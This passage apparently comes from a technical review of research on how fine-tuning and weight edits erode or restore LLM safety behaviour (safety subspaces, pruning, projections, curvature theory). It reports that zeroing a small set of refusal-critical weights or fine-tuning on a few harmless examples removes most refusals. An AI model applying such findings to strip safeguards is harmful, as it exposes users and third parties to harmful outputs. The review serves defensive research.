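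Chen and colleagues tried noise training on a version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights and obtained a wider basin. That supports the basic idea, but the model is about one-sixtieth the size of Qwen2.5-7B. Models that small have little ability to solve mathematical problems or write programs, and plain GPT-2 wasn't trained to refuse dangerous requests. The experiment can't show whether noise training would protect those capabilities in a larger chatbot, or how much it would reduce performance at that scale. The method also changes a model's original training, so it doesn't help a developer who has to edit an existing model.

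Wider basins alone would not make the certified distance long enough to cover fine-tuning. If noise training allowed a model to tolerate five times as much noise, the certified distance in the worked case would grow from 0.0038 to 0.019, about a quarter of the shortest fine-tuning distance that Chen and colleagues measured. Larger models don't solve this either, because for a given σ and p the certified distance does not depend on the number of weights.

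The practical case for flatter models is stronger than the certificate. Watts and colleagues found that small language models forgot much less during fine-tuning if their pretraining had favoured flat regions. The weight changes they tested came from actual fine-tuning and were large enough for the models to learn something new. A developer can therefore reasonably prefer a model with a wide basin, but still has to measure how the actual edit affects each capability.

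## Whether safety occupies its own directions in the weights

No certified distance covers a useful edit in every direction, so a developer may instead look for the directions that matter to safety. Researchers have proposed that a model's safe behaviour depends on a small set of weight directions, called a safety subspace. If a model had one, a developer could strengthen its refusals by moving the weights only within the subspace, and could make the model flatter users less without weakening its refusals by keeping that edit outside the subspace.

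These two uses need different guarantees. Let S be the subspace and L_safe the loss on examples of safe replies. For moves of a useful length, the developer wants

L_c(θ + Δ) ≤ L_c(θ) + ε when Δ lies in S, and

L_safe(θ + Δ) ≤ L_safe(θ) + ε when Δ is at right angles to S.

Under the first condition, safety edits within S preserve every listed capability c. Under the second, edits outside S preserve safety. The second can't hold for every edit outside a small S. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful, so an edit that destroys its ability to understand language also damages its refusals. We can realistically hope only that the condition holds for edits that leave such shared abilities intact.

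### Weights that matter mainly for refusals

Wei and colleagues looked for a safety region in two Llama 2 chat models. Like Shapira and colleagues, they scored each weight with a first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing it. They computed one set of scores on refusals of harmful requests and another on replies to ordinary instructions. They then selected the weights that scored highest on refusals, excluding those that also scored highly on ordinary instructions.

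Zeroing the rest, less than 3% of the weights, raised the share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse from 0 to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six language and reasoning tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Guessing would score about 37.5%, because three of the tests offer two answers and three offer four, so a fall from 58% to 50% would remove about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing.

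The subtraction was needed to preserve accuracy. When Wei and colleagues zeroed the weights with the highest safety scores without first dropping the shared ones, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. They found the same pattern with directions instead of individual weights. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 output directions in each matrix, after subtracting those needed for ordinary instructions, weakened refusals and largely preserved accuracy. Removing only the most important direction for refusals, without the subtraction, cut accuracy to 38%.

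These results support the first condition, at least for edits that weaken safety. The second condition has much less support. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety and fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests when nothing was frozen and 89% when 67% of the weights were frozen. Freezing helped noticeably only with ten training examples, where it cut compliance from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, freezing the weights a refusal depends on may not protect it, even when a developer knows exactly which weights those are.

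### The direction from the base model to the chat model

Many developers publish both a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a chat model trained further to be helpful and safe. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, subtract the weights of the first from those of the second and call the difference d the alignment direction. During later fine-tuning, they minimise

L_task(θ + Δ) + λ‖Δ_⊥‖²,

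where Δ_⊥ is the part of the weight change at right angles to d. The penalty leaves the model free to move along d and discourages everything else.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to sort news stories by topic, with harmful examples making up 0% to 20% of the training data. On average, the model gave unsafe replies to 21.5% of malicious instructions after ordinary fine-tuning and to 4.1% after fine-tuning with the penalty. Accuracy on the news task was 83.3% without the penalty and 83.8% with it. The method also gave lower harm scores than ordinary fine-tuning on three other tasks and three other models.

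The benefit is real, but it may have little to do with d. The harmful updates that Yang and colleagues measured had an average cosine of 0.0006 with d, so less than a millionth of their squared length lay along it. If d is one long vector, ‖Δ_⊥‖² is therefore almost equal to ‖Δ‖², and the penalty mostly keeps the update short. (If the formula applies to each matrix separately, nothing is orthogonal to a square difference matrix of full rank, so the penalty is zero.) In their ablation, penalising movement along d did not reduce harm, as one would expect if the updates barely moved that way. Lisa, one of the methods they compared, also limits how far the weights drift and did worse, but it changes training in other ways too. A comparison with a plain penalty on the update's length, using the same λ, is still needed.

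Yang and colleagues also report that Llama 2 stayed safe for a move of 0.129 along d but only 0.0099 along a harmful fine-tuning direction. They attribute the danger to directions at right angles to d. Something else about the harmful direction must make it dangerous, because nearly all random directions are also roughly at right angles to d, and Peng and colleagues found that random moves left refusals intact over a considerable distance.

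### Keeping only the safety part of a weight change

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repair a model's safety using a task vector. They fine-tune a safe model on 500 harmful requests with harmful answers, then reverse the resulting weight change to get a safety vector. Adding the whole vector to another model can restore refusals but damages other abilities, so they keep only part of it. To choose that part, they run the safe model on 128 harmful requests that it refuses, record each layer's outputs, and find the directions in which those outputs vary most. They project the safety vector onto these directions and add the result to the model that needs repair.

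Their best evidence for separability comes from a related test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a copy of the model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), then added only the projected part of the weight change to the original model. AdvBench is a set of harmful instructions, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Zhou and colleagues' versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original | Whole change | Projected change |
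|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, jailbreak prompts (%) | 81 | 92 | 92 |
| Safe replies, AdvBench (%) | 87 | 98 | 98 |
| GSM8K (%) | 82.8 | 81.0 | 84.5 |
| MMLU (%) | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| BBH (%) | 68.3 | 20.0 | 68.5 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions (%) | 81.7 | 35.0 | 81.9 |

The projection kept the whole safety gain and removed the damage to BBH and IFEval. This is close to what the first condition requires, although none of these benchmarks measures whether the model now refuses harmless requests.

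It is less clear whether the projection found directions specific to safety. A layer's outputs on refused requests also reflect grammar, topic and everything else the model needs to write a reply. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with other ways of merging and repairing models, but not with projecting onto directions taken from harmless prompts or onto an equal number of random directions. Projection also makes the weight change smaller, which could reduce the damage by itself. In their tests on fine-tuned models, refusals came close to 100% only when the projection kept most of the variety in the outputs, or when they scaled up the part they kept. So the useful part of the safety vector may not be confined to a few directions.

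### Restoring refusals where the task loss is flat

A fourth method doesn't identify a subspace at all. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, repair a fine-tuned model by moving its weights along

Δ = H_r⁻¹∇L_f.

Here ∇L_f is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples, which the repair tries to raise, and H_r is the Hessian of the loss on data the model should retain. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian shrinks the move in directions where the retained loss curves steeply. With curvatures of 100 and 1 and a gradient of (0.6, 0.8), the move is proportional to (0.006, 0.8). This is a softer version of the projection in CrispEdit. To keep the computation manageable, the repair works only with the weights of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to each chosen matrix instead of the matrix itself.

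| Bach and colleagues' versions of Llama-3.1-8B | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, AdvBench (%) | 1.4 | 25.5 | 3.0 |
| Loss on the fine-tuning task | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K (%) | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.5 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | 45.5 | 39.0 | 43.6 |
| ToxiGen, detecting toxic text (%) | 53.3 | 44.9 | 46.0 |
| Harmful replies when an attacker writes the opening words (%) | 47.4 | 78.4 | 63.0 |

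The repair restored most ordinary refusals and only slightly reduced performance on the fine-tuning task, but it removed only half of the extra vulnerability to the attack in the last row. On the two other models, the task loss rose by about 0.2, twice the 0.1 that Bach and colleagues allowed on the retained data. Still, the experiment shows that some changes to the weights greatly affect refusals with little effect on the tested capabilities.

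Bach and colleagues infer that safety occupies a distinct region that fine-tuning leaves largely undisturbed. Their main evidence is that the losses of the original and fine-tuned models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.995 across harmful examples, compared with −0.06 to 0.51 across general instructions. But correlation ignores the level of the loss. If fine-tuning halved the loss on every harmful reply, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though the model had become far more likely to give those replies. They also found that fine-tuning Llama 3 changed the curvature of two-dimensional slices of the landscape by 1.5% for harmful text and 20% for general text, but each slice covers only two of billions of directions, too few to show where safety lies.

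### What the largest weight changes amplify

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea with controls that the studies above lack. They used five models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model from the chat model and applied a singular value decomposition to the difference. The k strongest parts write along k output directions, which form the columns of a matrix U. The projector P = UUᵀ then divides any later weight change Δ into two:

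Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ.

The first term, the parallel part, lies in the candidate safety subspace. The second, the orthogonal part, is what remains after that subspace is removed. The controls replaced the k leading directions with k chosen at random from the same decomposition, or with directions from a random matrix. A second set of subspaces came from base models fine-tuned only on safe replies.

They then fine-tuned each chat model on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful replies. They kept only the parallel part of each change and measured accuracy on GSM8K or harmfulness on AdvBench, where another model graded replies from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions, alongside the first random control.

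| Ponkshe and colleagues' results | Before fine-tuning | Random quarter | Leading quarter | Whole change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (%), Llama-3.2-1B | 13 | 16 | 21 | 36 |
| GSM8K (%), Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47 | 50 | 53 | 61 |
| GSM8K (%), Qwen-2.5-3B | 61 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| GSM8K (%), Qwen-2.5-7B | 74 | 75 | 74 | 81 |
| GSM8K (%), Llama-2-7B | 20 | 23 | 24 | 30 |
| Harm score, Llama-3.2-1B | 2.80 | 3.11 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
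| Harm score, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1.55 | 1.66 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Harm score, Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.71 | 2.16 |
| Harm score, Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
| Harm score, Llama-2-7B | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

The leading directions accounted for no more of the weight change's squared length than random directions did, but they affected behaviour more. In the two smallest models, they amplified both kinds of learning. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally sensitive to changes along these directions, and that the directions are not specific to safety.

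The three larger models fit that conclusion less well. Their leading and random directions differ by at most one point on GSM8K, which could easily be chance with about 1,300 questions, but the difference in harm persists. For Llama-2-7B, the leading quarter of directions accounted for 36% of the full rise in harm and the random quarter for 10%. If harmful learning depended more on the leading directions, removing them should reduce harm more than it reduces mathematical ability.

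Ponkshe and colleagues also tested removal, using a training mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful replies. Training on this mixture raised the GSM8K score of Qwen-2.5-1.5B from 47% to 60% and its harm score from 1.55 to 2.16. As they removed more of the candidate subspace from the weight change, both scores fell together. Removing the leading directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones did, but reduced harm at about the same rate, so removing random directions worked better. In two of the Qwen models, MMLU scores and refusals of harmless requests stayed nearly constant as more directions were removed, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the pattern.

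#### How much the subspaces overlap

The remaining possibility was that safety had a subspace somewhere else. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the dominant directions of different weight changes. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where the squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries. It is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Two planes that meet at right angles in ordinary space share one line, so their overlap is ½. For random subspaces in d dimensions the expected value is max(k₁, k₂)/d, or about 0.024 for two subspaces of 100 dimensions among 4,096.

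The change that made a model safe and the change that made it harmful were never the pair that overlapped most. They should have been if safety had its own subspace, since they affect the same behaviour in opposite ways. In the chat models, the useful and harmful changes overlapped most, and in the models fine-tuned only on safe replies, the safety and mathematics changes did. The weight-space results also held for a model trained for safety with a different algorithm.

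Useful and harmful changes may overlap partly because both were made to the same chat model with the same training settings, whereas the chat model itself came from its developer's much longer training. The measure also compares only the dominant directions, so it could miss a small component specific to safety.

### Whether the findings conflict

That last limitation explains much of the apparent conflict in the evidence. Suppose that safety training moved the weights by 10 along a direction that improves replies of every kind and by 1 along a direction that affects only refusals. A singular value decomposition ranks the first direction highest, so a subspace with k = 1 contains only that direction. The subtraction used by Wei and colleagues would discard the first direction and keep the second. Ponkshe and colleagues could then be correct that the leading direction serves all kinds of learning,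 and Wei and colleagues could be correct that a small region affects mainly refusals.

The two studies' results agree where they test similar things. Removing what matters most for safety, without the subtraction, ruined the Llama 2 models' general abilities, and protecting the region each study had found didn't keep its models safe. The evidence for separability mostly concerns the first condition, that a safety edit can preserve other abilities, while the evidence against it mostly concerns the second, that other training can preserve safety. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety isn't linearly separable in language models, but this is broader than their tests, which cover the leading directions of particular weight changes.

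Researchers use "safety subspace" to mean different things. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), it consists of directions in which weight changes barely affect the outputs on harmful prompts, so fine-tuning should stay inside it. If the term instead meant the directions that carry safety, a developer would keep other edits out of them. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) defines the subspace by gradients and finds that one refusal example gives nearly the same update direction as a whole batch. This shows that training on different refusals changes the weights in similar directions, but arithmetic could depend on those directions too.

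The same method can find different safety regions when it is given different harmful requests. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran each of several methods, including the weight scores of Wei and colleagues, on ten sets of harmful requests. They then divided the number of components common to all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one. This ratio was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, though one method scored 0.01 on one model. After they removed components that also mattered for ordinary instructions, most ratios fell to between 0.08 and 0.37.

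Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable region, but they divide the number of weights common to all ten regions by the number that appear in any of them, and this ratio can be low even when the regions share most of their weights. Suppose each region has 100 weights, of which 75 are common to all ten and 25 are unique to it. The ratio is then 75/(75 + 250), or 0.23. For random regions of 1% of the weights, it would be almost zero. The results are therefore compatible with a stable core of weights plus others that vary between regions. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives some support for such a core. Removing a sparse set of weights before a model learned a narrow harmful task reduced the spread of misbehaviour to other topics, even when the task came from a different field, and the model still learned the task.

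### An experiment that could decide

The most informative test would use Wei and colleagues' subtraction method to find a subspace, then apply Ponkshe and colleagues' projections to it. Researchers would fix the subspace before fine-tuning, using a set of refusals and a set of ordinary instructions. They would fine-tune the model on a mixture of mathematics and harmful replies, then remove the part of the weight change that lies in the subspace.

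One control should remove the same number of random directions, and another should shorten the whole weight change to the same length, which would also settle the doubt about AsFT. The tests should use harmful requests from a new source, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a separate test set for each ability. If harm falls much further than mathematical ability, and by more than under either control, the subspace separates the two well enough to be useful. If they fall together, the conclusion of Ponkshe and colleagues extends to much more carefully chosen subspaces.

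The researchers should also run a version that blocks the subspace at every training step instead of removing it at the end. Training can't adapt to a removal that happens after it finishes, but it can adapt to blocking by producing the same harmful behaviour another way. Wei and colleagues suspect this happened when they froze weights. If removal worked and blocking failed, that would mean harmful learning uses the safety directions by default but doesn't need them. A developer could then use the subspace to repair a finished model, but not to guarantee that the model stays safe during further training.

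## How training steps drift into directions that damage safety

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training on harmless data can move a model's weights in the directions its safety depends on. They also prove a version of the argument that random updates should miss those directions almost entirely, and so leave refusals alone even without any protection, if the model has billions of weights and its safety depends on only a few directions.

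Let F be the Fisher matrix for safe replies, which approximates the curvature of the safety loss. If a model with n weights moves a distance η in a random direction, the expected rise in the safety loss is

(η²/2n) × Tr(F), plus an error of order η³.

Tr(F)/n is the average curvature over all directions. A few sharply curved directions among billions barely change this average, or the effect of random noise in the weights, but moving the weights along one of them would do serious damage.

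Training on harmless data often does far more damage than this. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and replies. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in 25 training steps. Other abilities also declined. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, and after 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, close to guessing.

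### How a path can bend towards sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues explain the damage with three conditions on the model at the start of training, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H its Hessian, and let P project onto the d directions with the highest curvature in F. The conditions are:

1. Safety is sensitive to few directions. The d largest eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and the others add up to at most ε.
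2. The first update nearly avoids those directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them, so ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ.

The matrix F measures how much moving the weights would harm safety, and H measures how the fine-tuning gradient changes as the weights move. The factor F^½ scales each direction by the square root of its safety curvature.

The derivation treats training as continuous movement down the gradient, with time t roughly equal to the learning rate times the number of steps. The weights start with velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes at the rate −Hg, so the velocity changes at the rate +Hg. To second order, the total movement is therefore

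θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg.

The second condition makes the first term nearly zero in the sensitive directions. The drift into them is then about ½t²PHg, which grows with the square of time. Since the damage is quadratic in the drift, it grows with the fourth power:

½‖F^½(½t²PHg)‖² ≥ γ²t⁴/8.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0. The fine-tuning loss is w₁ + 0.5w₁w₂, and the safety loss is 50w₂², which has a curvature of 100 along w₂ and zero along w₁. The fine-tuning gradient starts at (1, 0), so training at first changes only w₁, which reaches about −t after training for time t. The fine-tuning loss then has a slope of about −0.5t along w₂, so training raises w₂ at a rate of about 0.5t, and w₂ drifts to about 0.25t².

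The damage is 50 × (0.25t²)², or about 3.1t⁴. It is 0.005 at t = 0.2 and 0.08 at t = 0.4, so doubling the training time multiplies it by sixteen. The general formula gives the same result with this example's value of γ, which is 5. Springer and colleagues state the law with an extra factor of λ, but their proof ends without it, and γ already includes the safety curvature.

The fourth-power law applies from the first step only if the initial gradient avoids the sensitive directions exactly. If the gradient starts at (1, 0.01), the direct movement along w₂ exceeds the movement from bending until t = 0.04. Early in that period, doubling the time multiplies the damage by only about four.

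### Whether the damage is inevitable

Springer and colleagues' proof doesn't establish their claim that the damage is "structurally inevitable" when the three conditions hold. Their lower bound on the damage includes an error of order t³, while the predicted damage is of order t⁴. For short times, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error can cancel the predicted damage.

Suppose we change the example slightly, so that the perfectly safe models lie on the curve w₂ = 0.25w₁² instead of the line w₂ = 0, and the safety loss is 50(w₂ − 0.25w₁²)². This loss has the same curvature at the starting point as before, so all three conditions hold with the same values. But the training path now bends the same way as the safe curve, so the damage at t = 1 is about 0.01, compared with 3.3 with the straight line.

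An appendix to the paper excludes this case by requiring the sensitive directions to turn slowly enough, with a constant ρ measuring the effect of the turn. The appendix states the requirement as γ > ρ, but its inequality contains γ/2 − ρ and so needs γ > 2ρ. The cubic error remains in this version.

The proof also assumes that the original model is already optimal on the safety data, so the safety loss has no slope there. A weaker assumption in another appendix still rules out a slope. Real models sometimes comply with harmful requests, so their safety loss may well have one. Training could then improve or worsen safety in proportion to t, and early in training this effect would be larger than one proportional to t⁴.

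The theory describes a plausible way for an initially harmless update to become harmful. Whether this happens in a given model depends on the shape of both losses beyond the starting point.

### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets, six of which had 100 examples each. They updated either all the weights or only the small matrices that LoRA adds. One dataset, Alpaca Top 100, contains ordinary instructions that other researchers had chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful examples. After training, another model graded the fine-tuned models' replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

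| Springer and colleagues' harmfulness scores | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, all weights | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum, summaries of dialogues | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
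| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful replies | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred mathematics problems made Qwen much more harmful but barely affected Llama. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness score fell slightly, to 1.10, after LoRA training on SamSum or GSM8K. They also class the financial and medical datasets as seemingly benign, but those datasets teach the model to give bad advice, so the first three datasets are better evidence about the effects of harmless training.

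#### The overlap score

To predict the damage, Springer and colleagues compute an overlap score for each weight matrix. They take the change that fine-tuning made to the matrix, compress it to a vector p of 4,096 numbers with a random projection, and calculate

overlap score = pᵀFp.

Here F is the Fisher matrix in the same compressed space, estimated from 100 safe replies. The score approximates ΔᵀFΔ, so half of it estimates the quadratic damage. Training all the weights on the openly harmful data or either set of bad advice produced higher scores than training them on the harmless datasets.

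The overlap score didn't clearly separate Alpaca Top 100 from the harmless data, even though training on that dataset raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for random Alpaca examples. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection added noise or that Alpaca was too varied. A low score also gives little assurance of safety for Qwen, which became almost as harmful after training on the mathematics problems as after Alpaca Top 100.

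With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which a Fisher matrix from the original model may not capture well. LoRA can still preserve refusals when there are few training examples. In Guo, Chen and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2.4% of harmful requests succeeded after LoRA training on 100 examples and 44.8% after training on 5,000.

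A developer can calculate the score only after training, because it depends on the final weight change. By then, testing the model on harmful requests gives more direct evidence of its safety.

#### The missing test of the fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues did not measure the fourth-power law, since they report harmfulness after training rather than the loss at successive times. They also did not measure the coupling in the third condition. The overlap score can't replace that measurement, because it would also be high if the first update had moved straight into the sensitive directions.

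They did check the first condition, and found that the eigenvalues of F fell sharply. Part of that drop is automatic, since a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that the top direction held, on average, 49% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27% for science questions, so the curvature for ordinary knowledge was also concentrated, though less than for safety.

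The third condition requires only the product Hg, which takes about as much work as a few gradients. Springer and colleagues say the second-order analysis takes too much computation, but this condition doesn't need the whole Hessian. To estimate the coupling, a tester can take the dot product of Hg with the gradient for each safe reply, square the results and average them.

To test the law, researchers could measure this coupling for several datasets and record the safety loss at many points early in training. The theory would have good support if doubling the training time multiplied the damage by about sixteen and more strongly coupled datasets did more damage. A factor of four would suggest that the update overlapped with sensitive directions from the start.

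The closest available measurements don't match the predicted drift, which is proportional to t² and so should start slowly and speed up. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples with LoRA and tracked its movement along danger directions, the task vectors from training on harmful replies. The drift quickly reached about 6 while the safety score fell from 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1.

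This suggests that harmless training can overlap with harmful training from the beginning. It doesn't refute the theory, because the danger directions may differ from the sensitive directions in F. When Wang and colleagues increased the dataset from 3,000 to 50,000 examples, the final drift rose only from about 8 to 12. If the t² law held for such long runs, it would have grown almost 280-fold.

### Fixed and recomputed projections

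Springer and colleagues argue that the bending path explains why null-space projections fail. But their theorem concerns ordinary training whose first update happens to avoid the sensitive directions. A method that removes the sensitive part of every update follows a different path. In the version of the example with a straight safe line, deleting the w₂ component at each step keeps w₂ at zero, so safety is never damaged.

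The curved version has the opposite result: with the same fixed projection, w₁ moves to −t while w₂ stays at zero. The projection causes damage of 3.1t⁴ because it stops the model from following the safe curve. Fixed projections are therefore reliable only while the sensitive directions stay roughly the same.

A developer can keep the model closer to the safe curve by recomputing the projection as the weights move, as Ikram and colleagues did in CrispEdit's image experiment. If the developer divides the move along w₁ into ten equal parts and recomputes at the start of each, the model ends a tenth as far from the curve as it would with a fixed projection, and the damage is a hundredth as large. Springer and colleagues accept in principle that recomputing helps. They say that a projection gives only temporary protection unless it keeps tracking the sensitive directions.

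Guo, Chen and colleagues found that the geometry can change quickly. After training on 100 harmless examples, the highest curvature in one matrix of the last layer was 11.2 times its earlier value for refusals, but only 1.2 times for science questions. However, the loss of refusals could have caused this increase rather than resulted from it. The curvature estimate uses the squared slope of the log-probability of refusing. For a single token with probability p, the slope with respect to the token's own score is 1 − p. Its square is 0.0001 when p is 0.99 and 0.25 when p is 0.5, so the measured curvature tends to rise when a model stops refusing, whatever the reason.

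In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested recomputation directly. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on medicine, then law, then programming. During training, they removed most of each update's component along the sensitive directions. After each field, they recomputed those directions and merged the new ones with the old. The safety score in the table combines refusals, truthfulness and a test of social bias.

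| Guo, Wu and Yiu's versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safety score | Score in the three fields |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA training | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| SafeAnchor with directions fixed at the start | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| SafeAnchor with recomputed directions | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Recomputing the directions added 5.1 points, but keeping them fixed already prevented most of the loss. Both versions also penalised changes to predictions on safety examples and briefly retrained the model if refusals fell too far, so the projection doesn't account for all of the improvement. Even the full method lost about two points per field. After five fields, its safety score was 81.6, compared with 24.9 for ordinary training.

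SafeAnchor recomputes only between fields, so the experiment provides little evidence about bending within one training run. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that recomputes every K steps. It protects general abilities during safety training, as a developer would need to do to reduce flattery without harming arithmetic. Each recomputation requires one extra gradient for each protected set of examples. The protection is only first-order, and it weakens as the weights move away from where they were at the last recomputation.

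### Choosing examples that cause less drift

Developers can also reduce the damage by changing the training data. Bach and colleagues study continual safety alignment, which means training a model on one task after another while keeping it inside its safety basin. Their method discards examples with unusually high or low losses, then trains on the remaining examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. The examples with the longest gradients often had very short answers, unlike the wordy replies chat models usually give.

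Three models were trained on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the stages of training. The O-LoRA method gives each new task its own directions, at right angles to those of earlier tasks.

| Bach and colleagues' harmful requests that succeeded (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
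|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Medium gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Shortest gradients | 8.4 | 13.3 | 3.0 |

Selecting examples with medium gradients worked better than random selection on all three models, so the benefit doesn't come only from using fewer examples. Selecting those with the shortest gradients was safer still, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The method increases computation by 51%. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points for medium gradients on Llama, mostly because safety differed between stages.

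Limiting the size of the gradients during training, without removing any examples, reduced the success rate on Qwen2.5 only from 36.7% to 31.2%. Bach and colleagues conclude that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the gradients. But their optimizer, AdamW, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so it may have undone much of the limit's effect.

Wang and colleagues ranked harmless examples another way, by how much more their updates pointed towards a danger direction than towards a safety direction. They divided the ranking for one dataset into five groups of 1,000 and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. Harmful requests succeeded 71.3% of the time after training on the riskiest group and 2.6% of the time after training on the safest.

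Careful selection of training examples doesn't guarantee safety on its own. Guo, Chen and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful examples. After training on them, 52.7% of harmful requests still succeeded, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. This fits the idea that avoiding harmful directions at the start isn't enough, but it may also be that gradients that differ from one harmful gradient still overlap with other sensitive directions.

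A few safety examples were enough to restore the lost refusals. Ten brought the success rate of harmful requests back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. A developer who can't prevent the drift may therefore be able to repair it with little work, at least for requests like those in the test.

### Adding a finished vector

Adding a task vector moves the weights in one step, so the path cannot bend during the edit. But the vector includes any drift from the training that produced it. In the example with the straight safe line, training until t = 0.4 produces the vector (−0.4, 0.04). Adding this vector at full strength causes damage of 0.08, the same as the training did.

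The two approaches differ at other strengths. Halving the vector gives (−0.2, 0.02), which causes damage of 0.02. Stopping the training halfway gives about (−0.2, 0.01), which changes w₁ by the same amount but causes damage of only 0.005. Above full strength, scaling the vector does less damage. Doubling it causes damage of 0.32, while training for twice as long causes about 1.3. A developer who wants a weaker edit should therefore test earlier versions of the fine-tuned model as well as smaller coefficients.

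A single step is also easier to bound. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, look for the update that most improves a target task, subject to

½ΔᵀFΔ ≤ b and ‖Δ‖ ≤ r.

In their method, F is the Fisher matrix for a set of reference prompts where the model's behaviour should stay the same. They prove that the average KL divergence on those prompts is then at most b + Mr³/6, where M bounds the third derivatives near the original model. As with CrispEdit, Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on changes in probability. For example, if b and the cubic term are each 0.0001, the average probability of an unwanted reply can rise by at most one percentage point. The bound depends only on where the step ends, so it applies to a finished vector regardless of how the developer obtained it.

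Jung and colleagues use the ideal step only to select training examples, then fine-tune the model on them as usual. Their bound covers the ideal step, but not the fine-tuned model. A developer who adds a vector directly can calculate b and r for it, but still needs a valid value of M, which is as hard to establish for a large network as the other smoothness constants.

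## Side effects outside the test set, and what testing can show

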